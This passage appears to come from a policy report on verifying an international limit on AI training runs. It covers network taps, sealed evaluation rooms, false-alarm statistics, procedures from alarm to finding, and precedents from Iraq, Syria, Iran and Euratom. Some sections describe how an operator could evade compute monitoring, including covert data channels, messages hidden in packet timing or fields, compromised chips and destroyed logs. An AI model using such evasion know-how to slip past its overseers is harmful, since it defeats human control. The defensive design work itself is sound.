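Cankaya's draft combines taps, hashes, sampling and re-running in one system for two rival states. It assumes that the inspected government may be working with all its companies to hide a violation, and that the inspecting government may be trying to steal models and customers' data. But each wants to avoid being caught, so a cheater has to fool every layer every time, since one successful random check would expose the cheating.

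A network tap copies the data that passes through a cable. The design puts taps on the links that connect groups of AI servers with the outside world, because these carry customers' requests and the model's answers. It then works as follows:

1. The tap calculates hashes of all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. It has no software that anyone could reprogram. A passive glass splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends, so the operator can recalculate the hashes and confirm that no secrets are leaving with them.
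2. The operator keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it exactly, and writes a manifest that explains which work each part belongs to.
3. The inspectors pick hashes at random and send their choice through a one-way link to a sealed evaluation room inside the data centre.
4. The operator supplies the data behind those hashes. At least three separate sets of computers, trusted respectively by the operator, the inspectors and a third party, check that the data match the hashes. They repeat the computation and test whether it was allowed.
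5. If they all agree, the room releases an answer in a form that both sides have approved in advance. When nothing is wrong, this could be simply a list of the hashes that passed. If they disagree, nothing leaves and an investigation begins.

The evaluation room needs powerful chips that neither side fully trusts. Cankaya proposes giving these chips the inputs but not the operator's claimed answer. A small device, simple enough for its owner to examine thoroughly, compares the chips' answer with the claimed one. A compromised chip can't forge a match because it never receives the claimed answer.

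The operator fails the check if data are missing or don't match their hash. If the data match but repeating the computation gives a different result, the cause could be a false manifest or a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate.

The taps exist only as a design. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) describe a gateway that also rewrites the optional parts of each data packet and evens out the timing, because an operator could hide messages in either. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts.

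Cankaya sets targets for the whole system rather than estimates. It should work with existing AI chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 per cent of the price of the monitored hardware, ideally less than 1 per cent. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 for an H100, the example site's chips cost about $620 million, so the cost targets are about $62 million and $6 million.

A zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation was correct without revealing the data, might eventually replace the sealed room. For a fairly small language model, one proof took an Nvidia A100 about 13 minutes. On Cankaya's figures, 100 chips could prove about 11,000 answers a day, and if none failed, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of answers broke the rules. For a model 100 times larger, each proof would take about ten times as much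 computation.

### Gaps in the design

The design handles inference much better than training, which is its most serious gap for a rule on training runs. In the comments on the draft, Cankaya suggested starting with inference and testing finished models until methods for training are ready. One reader objected that repeating training exactly would force a developer to freeze its entire software system, and that serious work would move to unmonitored chips. Cankaya answered that inference already gives identical results under fixed conditions. The reader accepted this but still considered training much harder.

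The design could still help with the example. If the operator declares only inference, inspectors could require it to divide the site into 50 groups of 400 chips that can exchange data only through tapped links. One group would need about two years for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A faster run would need many groups, and the traffic between them would pass through the taps. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of requests, estimate how much chip time all the traffic should have taken, and ask what the chips were doing for the rest of March. The method is much weaker at a site with permission to train, because its chips need very fast connections that are difficult to tap.

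Taps also don't stop a forbidden run, and only make it hard to get the result out through the cables. The building must have no other way out for data, though Cankaya considers it more realistic to hold any secret channel below a kilobit per second than to eliminate it. That limit should be enough to keep trained models inside, since a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send at that speed. Somebody could still carry a model out on a drive, so inspectors also need to monitor who enters and what equipment they handle.

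Engineers still have to find out whether passive splitters work reliably on the fastest links under real conditions, and nobody has built the gateway's packet-cleaning part in fixed hardware. Cankaya also leaves open how to install and power the taps securely. The design does not cover hidden data centres or the political questions about what an investigation involves.

### Six layers and their readiness

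Baker and colleagues take a broader approach than Cankaya. They describe six layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance by itself:

| Layer | Main strength | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Most detailed view of what chips do | Untrusted suppliers; some chips may need replacing | Some versions are common, but not secure enough |
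| Network taps | Can be added to existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware beside the chips | Needs research and testing |
| Power meters and other sensors, with re-running | Can be added to existing chips | Needs a trusted cluster for the analysis | Needs research and testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Simple | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Could start with little preparation |
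| Interviews | Simple | People may lie successfully | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | One state can act alone | Others can't easily check the claims | Already in use for other purposes |

They think an operator could probably get round the three technical layers until substantial research, building and hostile testing have been done. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but many of the tools don't exist yet. This broadly agrees with the estimate by Harack, Trager and colleagues that checks on data-centre computations need about five years of serious effort. The 2026 experiments have since produced error rates for the third layer, but only on single chips and simulated buildings.

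The reference design is mainly an elaborate version of the second layer. It deliberately avoids relying on the first, and it uses sensors to detect secret transmissions rather than to measure computing. Baker and colleagues prefer several layers, so that an operator who defeats one still faces the others. If two methods each miss 20 per cent of violations for unrelated reasons, only 4 per cent of violations escape both.

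The technical layers are less independent than that calculation assumes. Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster to analyse their data, so an attacker who compromises the cluster weakens both. Kimpson and colleagues showed that power readings tightly limit how much work could be hidden only if inspectors can repeat the declared work. Interviews are worth having even alongside very good instruments, because an engineer's testimony fails for different reasons.

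Baker and colleagues designed their scheme for rules that cover thousands of chips running for several months. The example site needs only two weeks, so its inspectors would have to analyse their data within days. They could begin with chip counts, seals, interviews and a power meter for each hall, read at least twice a second. The operator would file hashes of its logs every day, and inspectors could test the taps in one hall that serves only customers before relying on them elsewhere.

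## From an anomaly to a formal finding

Meters and seals will raise alarms from the first month, and most of them will be false. Before the inspection body accuses anyone, it needs a standard procedure for testing alarms and standard wording for reporting the results.

### Why most first alarms are false

Suppose the body covers 200 sites and checks each one every month, which makes 2,400 checks a year. In 12 of these checks the site really is breaking the rule. The test detects 90 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the checks where nothing is wrong. A year then brings:

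true alarms = 12 × 0.90 = 10.8

false alarms = 2,388 × 0.01 = 23.9

False alarms occur in 1 per cent of checks at compliant sites, and these checks outnumber those at non-compliant sites by 199 to 1. As a result, only 31 per cent of the alarms are real, and a body that accused every site with an alarm would be wrong about two times in three.

Retesting the 35 or so sites with alarms can remove nearly all the false alarms. If the second test has the same error rates as the first but makes its mistakes for unrelated reasons, it confirms 9.7 of the true alarms and only 0.24 of the false ones, so about 98 per cent of the confirmed alarms are real. However, inspectors then miss 2.3 of the 12 breaches instead of 1.2.

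The improvement depends on the tests being independent. Two readings from the same badly calibrated meter will agree and both be wrong. The next table shows what happens if some false alarms have a cause that always misleads the second test too.

| False alarms with a shared cause | False alarms left after the second test | Confirmed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 98% |
| One in ten | 2.6 | 79% |
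| Half | 12.1 | 45% |
| All | 23.9 | 29% |

In the last row, adding a second test is slightly worse than using a single test, because it removes no false alarms and misses a few real breaches. Inspectors should therefore confirm an alarm with a different kind of evidence. If the power meter raised it, they can rerun sampled records and analyse them on separate computers. For the same reason, Cankaya wants the computers in the sealed evaluation room to come from independent suppliers and share as little code as possible.

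The more breaches the threat of inspection deters, the weaker an alarm becomes as evidence of one. If most operators are deterred and only one check a year involves a real breach, two independent alarms mean a 77 per cent chance that a breach has occurred. Inspectors would need a third test to get above 99 per cent.

### Seven steps from alarm to finding

At the example site, suppose the alarm comes after seven days near full load that the declarations don't explain. The procedure could then run as follows:

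| Step | Deadline after the alarm | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Log the anomaly | 1 hour | An inspector records the readings, the instrument and the declaration they contradict |
| 2. Repeat the test | 6 hours | A colleague checks the load with a different instrument |
| 3. Ask the operator | 18 hours | The operator preserves its records and explains what the chips were doing |
| 4. Widen access | 76 hours | Inspectors enter the halls on two hours' notice, sample the logs and interview staff |
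| 5. Get a second review | 100 hours | A team that took no part in the inspection looks for innocent explanations |
| 6. Hear the other side | 124 hours | The operator and its government read the draft and answer it |
| 7. Issue the finding | 144 hours | The inspection body sends out the finding with the reply and any dissent |

The finding would arrive 13 days after the run began. At 40 per cent utilisation, the site would have performed 9 × 10^24 operations by then, leaving the decision body a day and a half before the run passed the limit. At its best plausible speed, the site would have finished before the alarm. That is a good reason to start the clock earlier when a detector identifies the rhythm of training.

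At the error rates above, only about ten of the year's 35 alarms would get past the second step. Inspectors should still keep the rest in the log, because a site whose alarms keep disappearing on the second test may have a bad meter or an operator who has learned to react quickly.

The third step warns the operator, so the operator's duty to preserve records has to begin when it receives the question. Inspectors should ask an open question, such as what each hall was doing on 5 March, because asking whether the load came from a stress test would suggest an answer to the operator.

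The work of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, provides a model for the fifth step. Its Investigation and Identification Team examined three chemical attacks on the Syrian town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The team considered various hypotheses, and OPCW (2020) presented its conclusions as the only ones anyone could reasonably reach from all the information together. The team took about nine months. A 24-hour review of a data centre can't be as thorough, so the reviewers should have a list of innocent causes ready, along with the evidence each would leave.

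The right to reply does little good if the reply appears weeks after the accusation. In December 1998, UN weapons inspectors reported that Iraq had not fully cooperated with them. A second document of the same date, the United Nations' *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General* (1998), contained Iraq's 21-page account of the same inspections. An AI inspection body should likewise issue its finding and the operator's reply together. It should correct any factual errors the operator points out and print the remaining objections in the operator's own words, omitting only trade secrets.

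Reviewers who disagree with a finding should identify the specific evidence or inference they reject. The decision body can check a specific objection, such as that both tests relied on the same meter, but can do little with a general statement of doubt. A dissent shouldn't block the finding, because a government with one loyal national on the team would then have a veto.

### Four findings

Inspectors need more than two possible answers. If they can only clear a site or accuse it, they will have to misstate the many cases in which they don't know. The following four findings use the March readings as an example:

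| Finding | Model wording | What inspectors must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Discrepancy explained | "Power use did not match the declaration from 1 to 16 March. Inspectors tested the meter and confirmed that a fault caused the whole difference." | The explanation is more likely than any other, covers the whole gap and has support from evidence the operator doesn't control |
| Unable to verify | "Inspectors received the access they requested but could not establish what the chips did from 1 to 16 March; they have no evidence of a prohibited run and cannot rule one out. The operator could settle the question by providing the following." | They carried out every agreed check, and the evidence fits both compliance and a breach |
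| Access obstructed | "Inspectors asked to enter Hall 4 at 08:00 on 9 March. The referees upheld the request at 14:00. The operator had not opened the hall by 16:00. Inspectors do not know what it contains." | The request, the right to make it and the refusal are all practically certain |
| Prohibited activity shown | "The site very probably carried out an undeclared training run of 0.9 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP from 1 to 16 March. Inspectors rejected the following other explanations for the reasons given." | The breach is highly probable on at least two independent kinds of evidence, and no reasonable innocent explanation is left |

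The first finding matters to honest operators. Harack and colleagues list three purposes of verification: detecting breaches, deterring them, and building confidence by letting those who comply demonstrate it officially. If an alarm ends without a formal finding, the operator has nothing official to show a nervous customer or a rival government.

They also say that one of the main challenges of checking AI agreements is the "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims, such as the claim that a declaration leaves nothing out. "Unable to verify" will therefore be a fairly common finding, and governments shouldn't treat it as an implied accusation.

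Inspectors can also issue two findings about one site, one on the refusal of access and one based on evidence from elsewhere. The OPCW team never got into Syria, although the Security Council had ordered the Syrian government to give the organisation's personnel immediate access. It still reached conclusions from interviews, laboratory results and the remains of munitions. Inspectors who are refused entry to Hall 4 should likewise be able to use evidence they gathered elsewhere to make a finding against the operator.

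### How much proof an accusation needs

The OPCW team applied a standard of "reasonable grounds", which required enough reliable information, consistent with the other information, for an ordinarily prudent person to reasonably believe that someone took part in the use of chemical weapons. On that basis, the team concluded that Syrian air force aircraft had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once. According to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, the OPCW's staff had never before formally charged a member state with breaking the treaty's ban on use.

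A hostile reply, which the United Nations (2020) circulated as an official document, argued that the phrase showed the investigators had been "unable to reach an unequivocal conclusion". That is partly right. The team called its standard akin to "reasonable suspicion" and compared it with the International Criminal Court's standard for an arrest warrant, which is much lower than the court's standard for a conviction. But the team also said that it was not a court and could not make final findings of non-compliance. Its job was to establish facts for the OPCW's governing bodies and for any later trial.

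An arrest warrant starts a process in which prosecutors gather more evidence and a judge tests it, but a finding about a training run might lead to heavy penalties within days, with no second investigation. "Reasonable grounds" is therefore a sensible standard for widening access or for asking the decision body for a short pause, but it is too low for the fourth finding. If governments define "very probably" as at least 95 per cent, two alarms in the example above would meet the standard if they were independent, but not if even one false alarm in ten had a shared cause.

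Inspectors should also state how certain they are of each part of a finding. The OPCW team named the air force units and the airbases, and reasoned that such attacks only happen on orders from the top of the Syrian military. But it declined to say who had passed on the orders, because the evidence for the specific chain of command didn't meet its standard. In the March case, inspectors could say that the site very probably carried out an undeclared run, but only that the run probably exceeded the limit of 10^25 FLOP. If the 20 per cent margin assumed earlier for the estimate of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP covers 95 per cent of cases, the chance that the run exceeded the limit is only about 81 per cent.

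### Fault or fraud

A confirmed mismatch doesn't reveal its cause. A damaged disk produces the same failed hash check as a rewritten log. Cankaya discusses this "attribution problem" in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*. Cheating is less risky if others will accept malfunction as an excuse, but if inspectors treat every bug as a violation, false accusations will soon destroy the agreement. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree on an investigation that always ends in a finding of either technical error or malice, but leaves its design open.

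Trials before the system goes live can help inspectors tell stray faults from violations by measuring how often accurate records fail their checks. Suppose the trials show that one accurate record in 100,000 fails, and inspectors then check 3,000 records a month at each site. A compliant site will have a failure about once every three years. Two or more failures at one site in the same month will happen by chance about once a year across all 200 sites, and three or more about once a century. A forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a year at the example site would make about 4 per cent of the records false, causing about 120 failures a month, far too many to be explained by stray faults.

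An operator could still blame many failed records on a single accident. To repeat a computation exactly, inspectors need to know the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the operator divided the work between chips and how many requests each chip processed at once. If a clerk enters the wrong software version for a week, every record from that week may fail. Inspectors can test this explanation by correcting the entry and repeating the work. If the operator is right, the records should then pass.

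The inspectors' own devices can also be a source of faults. A spying device could be designed to fail deliberately and leak one bit of information each time, so Cankaya proposes an agreed limit on faults, above which they would raise suspicion. The limit should apply to both sides.

A procedure that always reaches an answer could look like this:

1. Inspectors read the record again from a backup that the operator has to keep in a second store. If the backup matches the hash, they log a storage fault and stop.
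2. They repeat the computation on equipment from another supplier. If it now gives the declared result, they examine the first machine.
3. They draw 300 more records from the same chips and days. Random faults are scattered, while a hidden run leaves false records close together.
4. The operator names a cause and demonstrates it in front of the inspectors, for example by making the bug happen again.
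5. If the demonstration fails, inspectors open the full logs on the site and interview the engineers separately.
6. After 70 hours the head of the inspection team has to choose. If the evidence points to a technical cause, or if the failure began in equipment under the inspectors' control, the answer is technical error. Otherwise the operator is responsible for the failed record.

The last step works like the burden of proof in court, where a judge must reach a verdict even when the evidence is inconclusive. It determines who is responsible for the record, but doesn't prove that anyone trained a forbidden model. Under the earlier access rules, missing or altered logs count as a refusal of access, so inspectors usually issue a finding of "access obstructed". They can make a more serious finding only if they have other evidence of a training run. If the inspectors' own equipment lost the data,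 the finding is "unable to verify" and the operator is not blamed.

Some honest operators will be blamed for faults they can't explain, because accepting unexplained malfunctions of any size would give every cheat an excuse. Inspectors can limit the harm by closing the case after the third step if a single record has failed and the neighbouring records are clean. Operators can protect themselves by keeping good backups.

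### Iraq from 1991 to 2003

The UN inspections in Iraq ran into all these difficulties. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, under international supervision. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) inspected these programmes, and the IAEA inspected the nuclear programme. *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), by UNSCOM's successor UNMOVIC, describes how the accounts went wrong. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed many weapons and chemicals in the summer of 1991, without inspectors present, and that most of the documents were gone too. It also hid its biological weapons programme until 1995.

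Inspectors could therefore prove that Iraq had lied, but could not work out how much it had destroyed. Some gaps were small, but those in the chemical accounts ran to hundreds of tonnes. For missiles, a table from the Parliament of Australia lists 819 that were imported, plus seven Iraqi-made ones that were "unaccounted for".

In November 1998, after months of restrictions, Iraq promised full cooperation. A month later Richard Butler, the head of UNSCOM, reported on Iraq's compliance, and Annan (1998) forwarded his report to the UN Security Council in *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*. Much of the report would serve as a model for a finding of "access obstructed", because Butler listed specific acts. Inspectors had asked for 12 sets of documents and received 64 pages in answer to one request. Iraqi officials set conditions that stopped one team from photographing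 bombs, and kept another out of a building because it was a Friday. At a Ba'ath Party headquarters, they demanded a formal letter saying what the inspectors were looking for. Butler also recorded that most of the routine monitoring visits had gone ahead with Iraq's cooperation. He concluded that he couldn't give the Council the assurances it needed, but did not claim that Iraq still had weapons.

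Iraq also made a version of the malfunction plea after laboratories found traces linked to the nerve agent VX on fragments of missile warheads. It claimed that someone had tampered with the samples taken to the United States, although three international teams of experts had already judged the results valid. An AI inspection body can make such claims easier to test by leaving the operator a sealed duplicate of everything its inspectors take.

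In the same letter, the IAEA in effect dissented, reporting that Iraq had given its nuclear inspectors the cooperation they needed. Annan called UNSCOM's picture "mixed" and offered the Council three options, ranging from holding off on a full review of Iraq's disarmament to going ahead with one. The next day the US and Britain began four days of bombing. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *UNSCOM Era Apparently Ended by American and British Bombardment* (1998), the bombing damaged the international consensus on Iraq. UN weapons inspectors didn't return for almost four years.

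When they did, the old questions were still open, except in the nuclear field, where IAEA (2003) reported that no disarmament issues had remained unresolved at the end of 1998. After 11 weeks of inspections, Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Security Council that his teams had visited more than 300 sites and found no banned weapons apart from a small number of empty chemical munitions (Blix, 2003, *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). An Iraqi document had led his staff to think that roughly 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for. Blix warned the Council not to assume that the agent still existed, but he did not rule it out.

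In the same briefing, Blix reported a clear breach. Iraq's own data showed that its Al Samoud 2 missile had flown further than the 150-kilometre limit. UNMOVIC asked Iraq to stop the test flights and called in experts from several countries, who met for two days and agreed unanimously that the missile could exceed the limit. The experts said they needed Iraq to clarify its data on a second missile, the Al Fatah, before they could judge it. In the terms used here, the Al Samoud 2 case was "prohibited activity shown", while the Al Fatah case was still at the stage of asking the operator.

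The US government read the gaps and its own intelligence very differently. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Council on 5 February that Iraq was clearing evidence from its sites, and showed two satellite pictures of trucks at a munitions depot. Blix replied that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movement could just as easily have been routine.

In early March, UNMOVIC grouped about 100 open questions into 29 clusters and set out what Iraq could do to resolve each one. This was meant to protect Iraq against "moving of the goalposts", where inspectors ask for new evidence once they have received the old. The war began about two weeks later. In June, Blix told the Council that up to the eve of the war his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons programmes. He repeated that long lists of missing items did not justify concluding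 that the items existed, according to UN News' *Still no conclusions about existence of Iraq’s weapons, Blix tells Security Council* (2003). After the invasion, American-led teams searched the country and found no stockpiles, although the US and its allies had gone to war largely on the claim that Iraq had them.

Blix's careful wording did not prevent this. Better wording can make misuse a little harder, so the model text for "unable to verify" puts the absence of evidence and the remaining doubt in one sentence, where a minister can't easily quote only half of it. The inspectors should also compare the size of the gap with the rule's threshold. If they can't account for 2 million chip-hours at the example site, they should add that a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million chip-hours.

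Iraq's government bore much of the blame for the gaps, and an AI rule has to discourage others from destroying records to get the milder finding. But a government that has already destroyed its records may be unable to prove its innocence. In February 2003 Iraq gave UNMOVIC the names of 83 people who it said had taken part in destroying the chemical weapons, so that inspectors could interview them. UNMOVIC also accepted that some questions might never have a satisfactory answer, and suggested that stronger future monitoring could partly make up for this. At the example site, inspectors who can't reconstruct what the chips did in March could ask for more meters and more frequent sampling from April.

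## Who decides after a finding

In the March example, governments receive the finding 13 days after the run began, when the site is about a day and a half short of the limit. Somebody then has to decide whether the run is a breach and whether to stop it. Arms control treaties usually give this decision to someone other than the inspectors, even though the inspectors know the evidence best. Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, describes the standard arrangement, in which a technical body of international civil servants reports to a council of member states. The council decides whether a breach has occurred and can take serious cases to the UN Security Council. The treaties cover monitoring at length but the later stages only briefly. Findlay explains that governments prefer to leave those stages vague because each knows that others could use the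 procedure against it.

### Arguments for separation

Inspectors can admit a mistake more easily if someone else decides the penalty. If they only report a meter reading and the meter turns out to be faulty, they can correct the report. If they had also halted a run, at a cost of millions of dollars, they would have a reason to defend that decision. Two rival governments may also accept facts from an inspection body that neither would allow to punish its companies.

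This benefit depends on how clearly the inspectors write. In 2003 the IAEA's staff decided they no longer had to use the word "non-compliance" in every report of a violation. Findlay approves because he thinks the states on the agency's Board should take responsibility for that judgement. But Iran later objected that the inspectors had never concluded it was in non-compliance, according to *Exposing Nuclear Non-Compliance*. A finding that gives the size and dates of an undeclared run leaves less room for this objection, because the decision body only has to compare the finding with the rule.

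Staff may also speak more freely to inspectors who can't fine their employer, though they know the inspectors will pass on what they hear. The threat of a penalty can encourage cooperation too. In two of the European cases below, the operators reported problems to the same institution that later punished them. Neither was trying to hide anything, so the cases are weak evidence about how an operator that was cheating would behave.

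The strongest argument is that consequences can distort evidence. Suppose inspectors think a breach has probability p. Let W be the harm from a wrongful finding and M the harm from a missed breach. They will sign if the expected harm of staying silent is greater than the expected harm of signing:

p × M > (1 − p) × W, which means p > W / (W + M)

If a wrongful finding is 19 times as bad as a missed breach, inspectors will want to be 95 per cent sure of a breach. If an automatic penalty then makes a wrongful finding five times as bad as before, they will want to be 99 per cent sure. Two independent alarms, which gave 97.6 per cent in the earlier example, will no longer be enough. The inspectors may become more cautious without noticing.

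Separation reduces this effect but does not remove it, because inspectors can guess what the decision body will do. If they expect it to impose the penalty half the time, they will still want to be about 98.3 per cent sure before making a finding, and the two alarms do not quite give them that certainty. They may also keep quiet if the decision body has ignored their last three findings, because they expect a fourth to bring them only trouble.

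The remaining argument for letting ministers decide is accountability. Cutting off a country's chip supply could wreck trade talks or provoke retaliation. Ministers, unlike inspectors, have a mandate to weigh those risks against the breach, and in some countries voters can remove them. However, ministers may also protect an ally. Findlay writes that the outcome of a nuclear case depends partly on the political balance within the IAEA's Board of Governors and on unrelated international disputes.

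### How existing bodies divide the work

| Body | Who finds the facts | Who determines a breach | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspectors, through the Director General | Board of Governors | The Board, with limited powers, and the UN Security Council |
| Euratom | The European Commission's inspectors | The European Commission | The Commission, with help from the member state |
| NTSB, the US accident investigator | Its own investigators | Nobody; it determines causes, not breaches | Regulators, if they accept its advice |
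| OPCW, for Syria since 2018 | Its investigation team | Its member states | Its member states and the UN Security Council |

#### The IAEA's chain

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report any non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 states. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to correct the violation at once, and it "shall report" the matter to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

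Findlay shows that the real process has many more stages. An inspector who finds a mismatch briefs a section head, who reports to a division director and to the agency's deputy head for inspections. The deputy decides whether the case is strong enough to take to the Director General. The Director General may then talk to the state's ambassador, write to a minister or visit the capital before going to the Board. In 1992, the Director General gave the Board only an oral report on Romania because the matter was already settled, but the Board still declared the country in non-compliance.

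Each stage gives an honest state a chance to correct an error quietly, but a serious case can also stall there. In an early dispute over North Korea, the mismatch was 60 grams of nuclear material, less than the 100 grams the agency counts as a discrepancy. Olli Heinonen, one of the inspectors, wanted to alert the Director General because he strongly suspected there was more. The staff did so only after considerable debate. If four officials in a row each forward 90 per cent of serious cases, the Board hears of only 66 per cent.

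The staff also brief the Board's members informally before reporting formally. According to Findlay, these briefings let the staff gauge whether the Board is willing to consider a conclusion of non-compliance, and protect them from a rush to judgement. The briefings also show the staff which conclusions would be unwelcome. An AI inspection body should give such briefings only after it has signed the finding.

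The safeguards agreements that states sign with the IAEA differ from the Statute in two ways. Under paragraph 19 of the model text, the Board "may" report a case to the Security Council, and it can do so without proof of a diversion if it finds that the agency "is not able to verify" that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The Board used both non-compliance and inability to verify as grounds against North Korea in 1993, as the full title of the IAEA's *Report By the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* shows.

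An AI rule needs to let the decision body act on a finding of "unable to verify". Otherwise, an operator could avoid every consequence by destroying its logs. But honest operators will also receive these findings, so the body should respond with protective steps, such as extra meters, and reserve penalties for breaches.

By 2015 IAEA staff had reported eight states to the agency's Board for violations. The Board declared six in non-compliance (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Romania and Syria) but not Egypt or South Korea. The total was still six in June 2022, according to the Vienna think tank VCDNP (2022). Findlay thinks the Board needs this freedom to judge each case because no fixed definition of non-compliance can settle every marginal one. The same freedom allows the kind of inconsistency that Iran tried to exploit.

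#### Euratom's combined powers

Inspectors for the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) work for the European Commission, which can also punish the companies they inspect. Under Article 83 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw special benefits, place a company under outside administrators for up to four months, or take away some or all of its nuclear material.

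In 1990 the European Commission appointed outside administrators for a nuclear fuel plant in Lingen, Germany. *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes a series of mistakes at the plant. On 8 May somebody left three boxes of low-enriched uranium, weighing about 147 kilograms, outside near the empty containers. Three days later another employee assumed that the containers holding the boxes were empty, replaced their radioactivity labels with labels marking them as empty, and sent them off with a shipment to the United States. The plant's parent company discovered the uranium in a routine radiation check on 15 May.

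The Lingen company told the Commission the next day. On 1 August, after an exchange of letters and a hearing, the Commission decided to put the company under administration for four months. It accepted that nobody had acted on purpose but thought the breach too serious for a warning. The administrators could enter any office and give any instruction to the staff, but only on matters connected with safeguards. They also needed the German government's approval, which it gave on 15 August (European Commission, 1990).

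On 6 October the company challenged the decision in court. Under Article 83 an appeal suspends the sanction unless the court orders otherwise. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) put the sanction back into force on 7 December, 62 days after the appeal and two weeks before the administration was due to end. This case was easy because the company accepted the facts and did not object to the administrators staying. If an operator trained a forbidden model and then appealed, a suspension of the same length would give the example site time for four more runs. An AI rule should therefore keep a halt in force during an appeal and compensate the operator if it wins.

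The Dounreay case in Scotland shows that a combined body can still be careful. A stocktaking in November 1991 revealed a large gap between the uranium in the plant and the uranium recorded in its books. Euratom's inspectors investigated, and the operator cleaned out the plant and counted again. The remaining gap was so small that the inspectors couldn't distinguish it from zero. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 4 March 1992* (1992) therefore contained only a warning about poor accounts. If the November figure had triggered a sanction automatically, the Commission would have punished the plant for losing uranium that it very probably still had.

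The Commission has continued to use warnings. It warned the operator of Sellafield, a large British nuclear site, about its accounting without finding that any material was missing (European Commission, 2006). It repealed that decision three years later, according to a Polish summary, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (European Commission, 2010). It also warned a Portuguese research centre with incomplete records in *Commission Decision (Euratom) 2021/1802 of 10 June 2021* (European Commission, 2021). Four cases are too few to show whether the Commission is reluctant to punish or whether most of the breaches were minor.

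Euratom also has advantages that a US-Chinese body would lack. It sanctions companies rather than governments, in states that have already accepted the Commission's powers and a common court.

#### Investigators who can only recommend

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends changes, but can't order an airline or a regulator to make them. US law bars the board's accident reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to hide mistakes. The Secretary of Transportation, whose department includes the aviation and rail regulators, must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

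A regulator can still reject a recommendation, or accept it and do little. For decades the NTSB called for systems that stop a train automatically before a collision. Congress required them only in 2008, after a crash in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways took until 2020 to finish installing them.

The NTSB's model suits accidents because everyone involved wants to know why the aeroplane crashed. In an inspection of a suspected training run, the operator may be hiding what happened. An AI body could still borrow the model's duty to answer, which would require the decision body to accept or reject each finding in writing and publish its reasons. The deadline would have to be in hours, because the example site could complete six runs in 90 days. A treaty could also stop prosecutors from using an engineer's interview against that engineer, while letting inspectors use it against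 the company.

### Iran in 2005 and 2025

The IAEA's staff began reporting on Iran's undeclared nuclear activities in 2003. On 24 September 2005 the agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance, but did not report the case to the Security Council until 4 February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium, and imposed its first sanctions in December, 15 months after the Board's finding. The delay left time for diplomacy, which is one reason governments want to control the timing, but Iran also continued its programme during those months.

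The next finding of non-compliance came almost 20 years later. The agency sent its members a highly critical report on 31 May 2025, and the Board voted on 12 June. The Board's resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), opened by commending the inspectors' work as "professional, independent and impartial". It then found that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations since 2019" amounted to non-compliance, as quoted in Kyabram Free Press' *Big step as Iran found in breach of nuclear obligations*. Nineteen states voted for it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and 11 abstained. The Board again did not refer Iran to the Security Council. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) described the vote as a warning before a possible referral.

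Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined in. Apart from the timing, there is little evidence that the vote caused the attack. UN News (2025) reported that rumours of an Israeli attack were already circulating when the Board voted. An air campaign on that scale also takes far longer than a day to plan, so the vote can't explain why Israel had a plan. The vote may have influenced the date or helped Israel justify the attack to other governments, but the timing doesn't show whether it did either. The attack also doesn't show that the finding was wrong, or that Israel would have held back if the Board had waited.

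Iran's own responses are easier to connect with the Board's decisions. After the June vote, Iran's atomic energy body reportedly announced plans for a new enrichment plant. In November the Board passed another resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the resolution prompted Iran to cancel an agreement on how inspections would resume at the bombed sites.

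The inspectors also lost access. By the end of June 2025 the IAEA had decided to withdraw them all from Iran for their safety (IAEA, 2025). By 19 November they had returned to many of the sites that had not been attacked, but the Director General told the Board that full inspections had not resumed (IAEA, 2025). In June 2026 the Board passed a further resolution, by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, and noted in it that the agency could not draw a conclusion about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared (IAEA, 2026). UN sanctions had returned in September 2025 through a "snapback" procedure that did not depend on the Board's finding.

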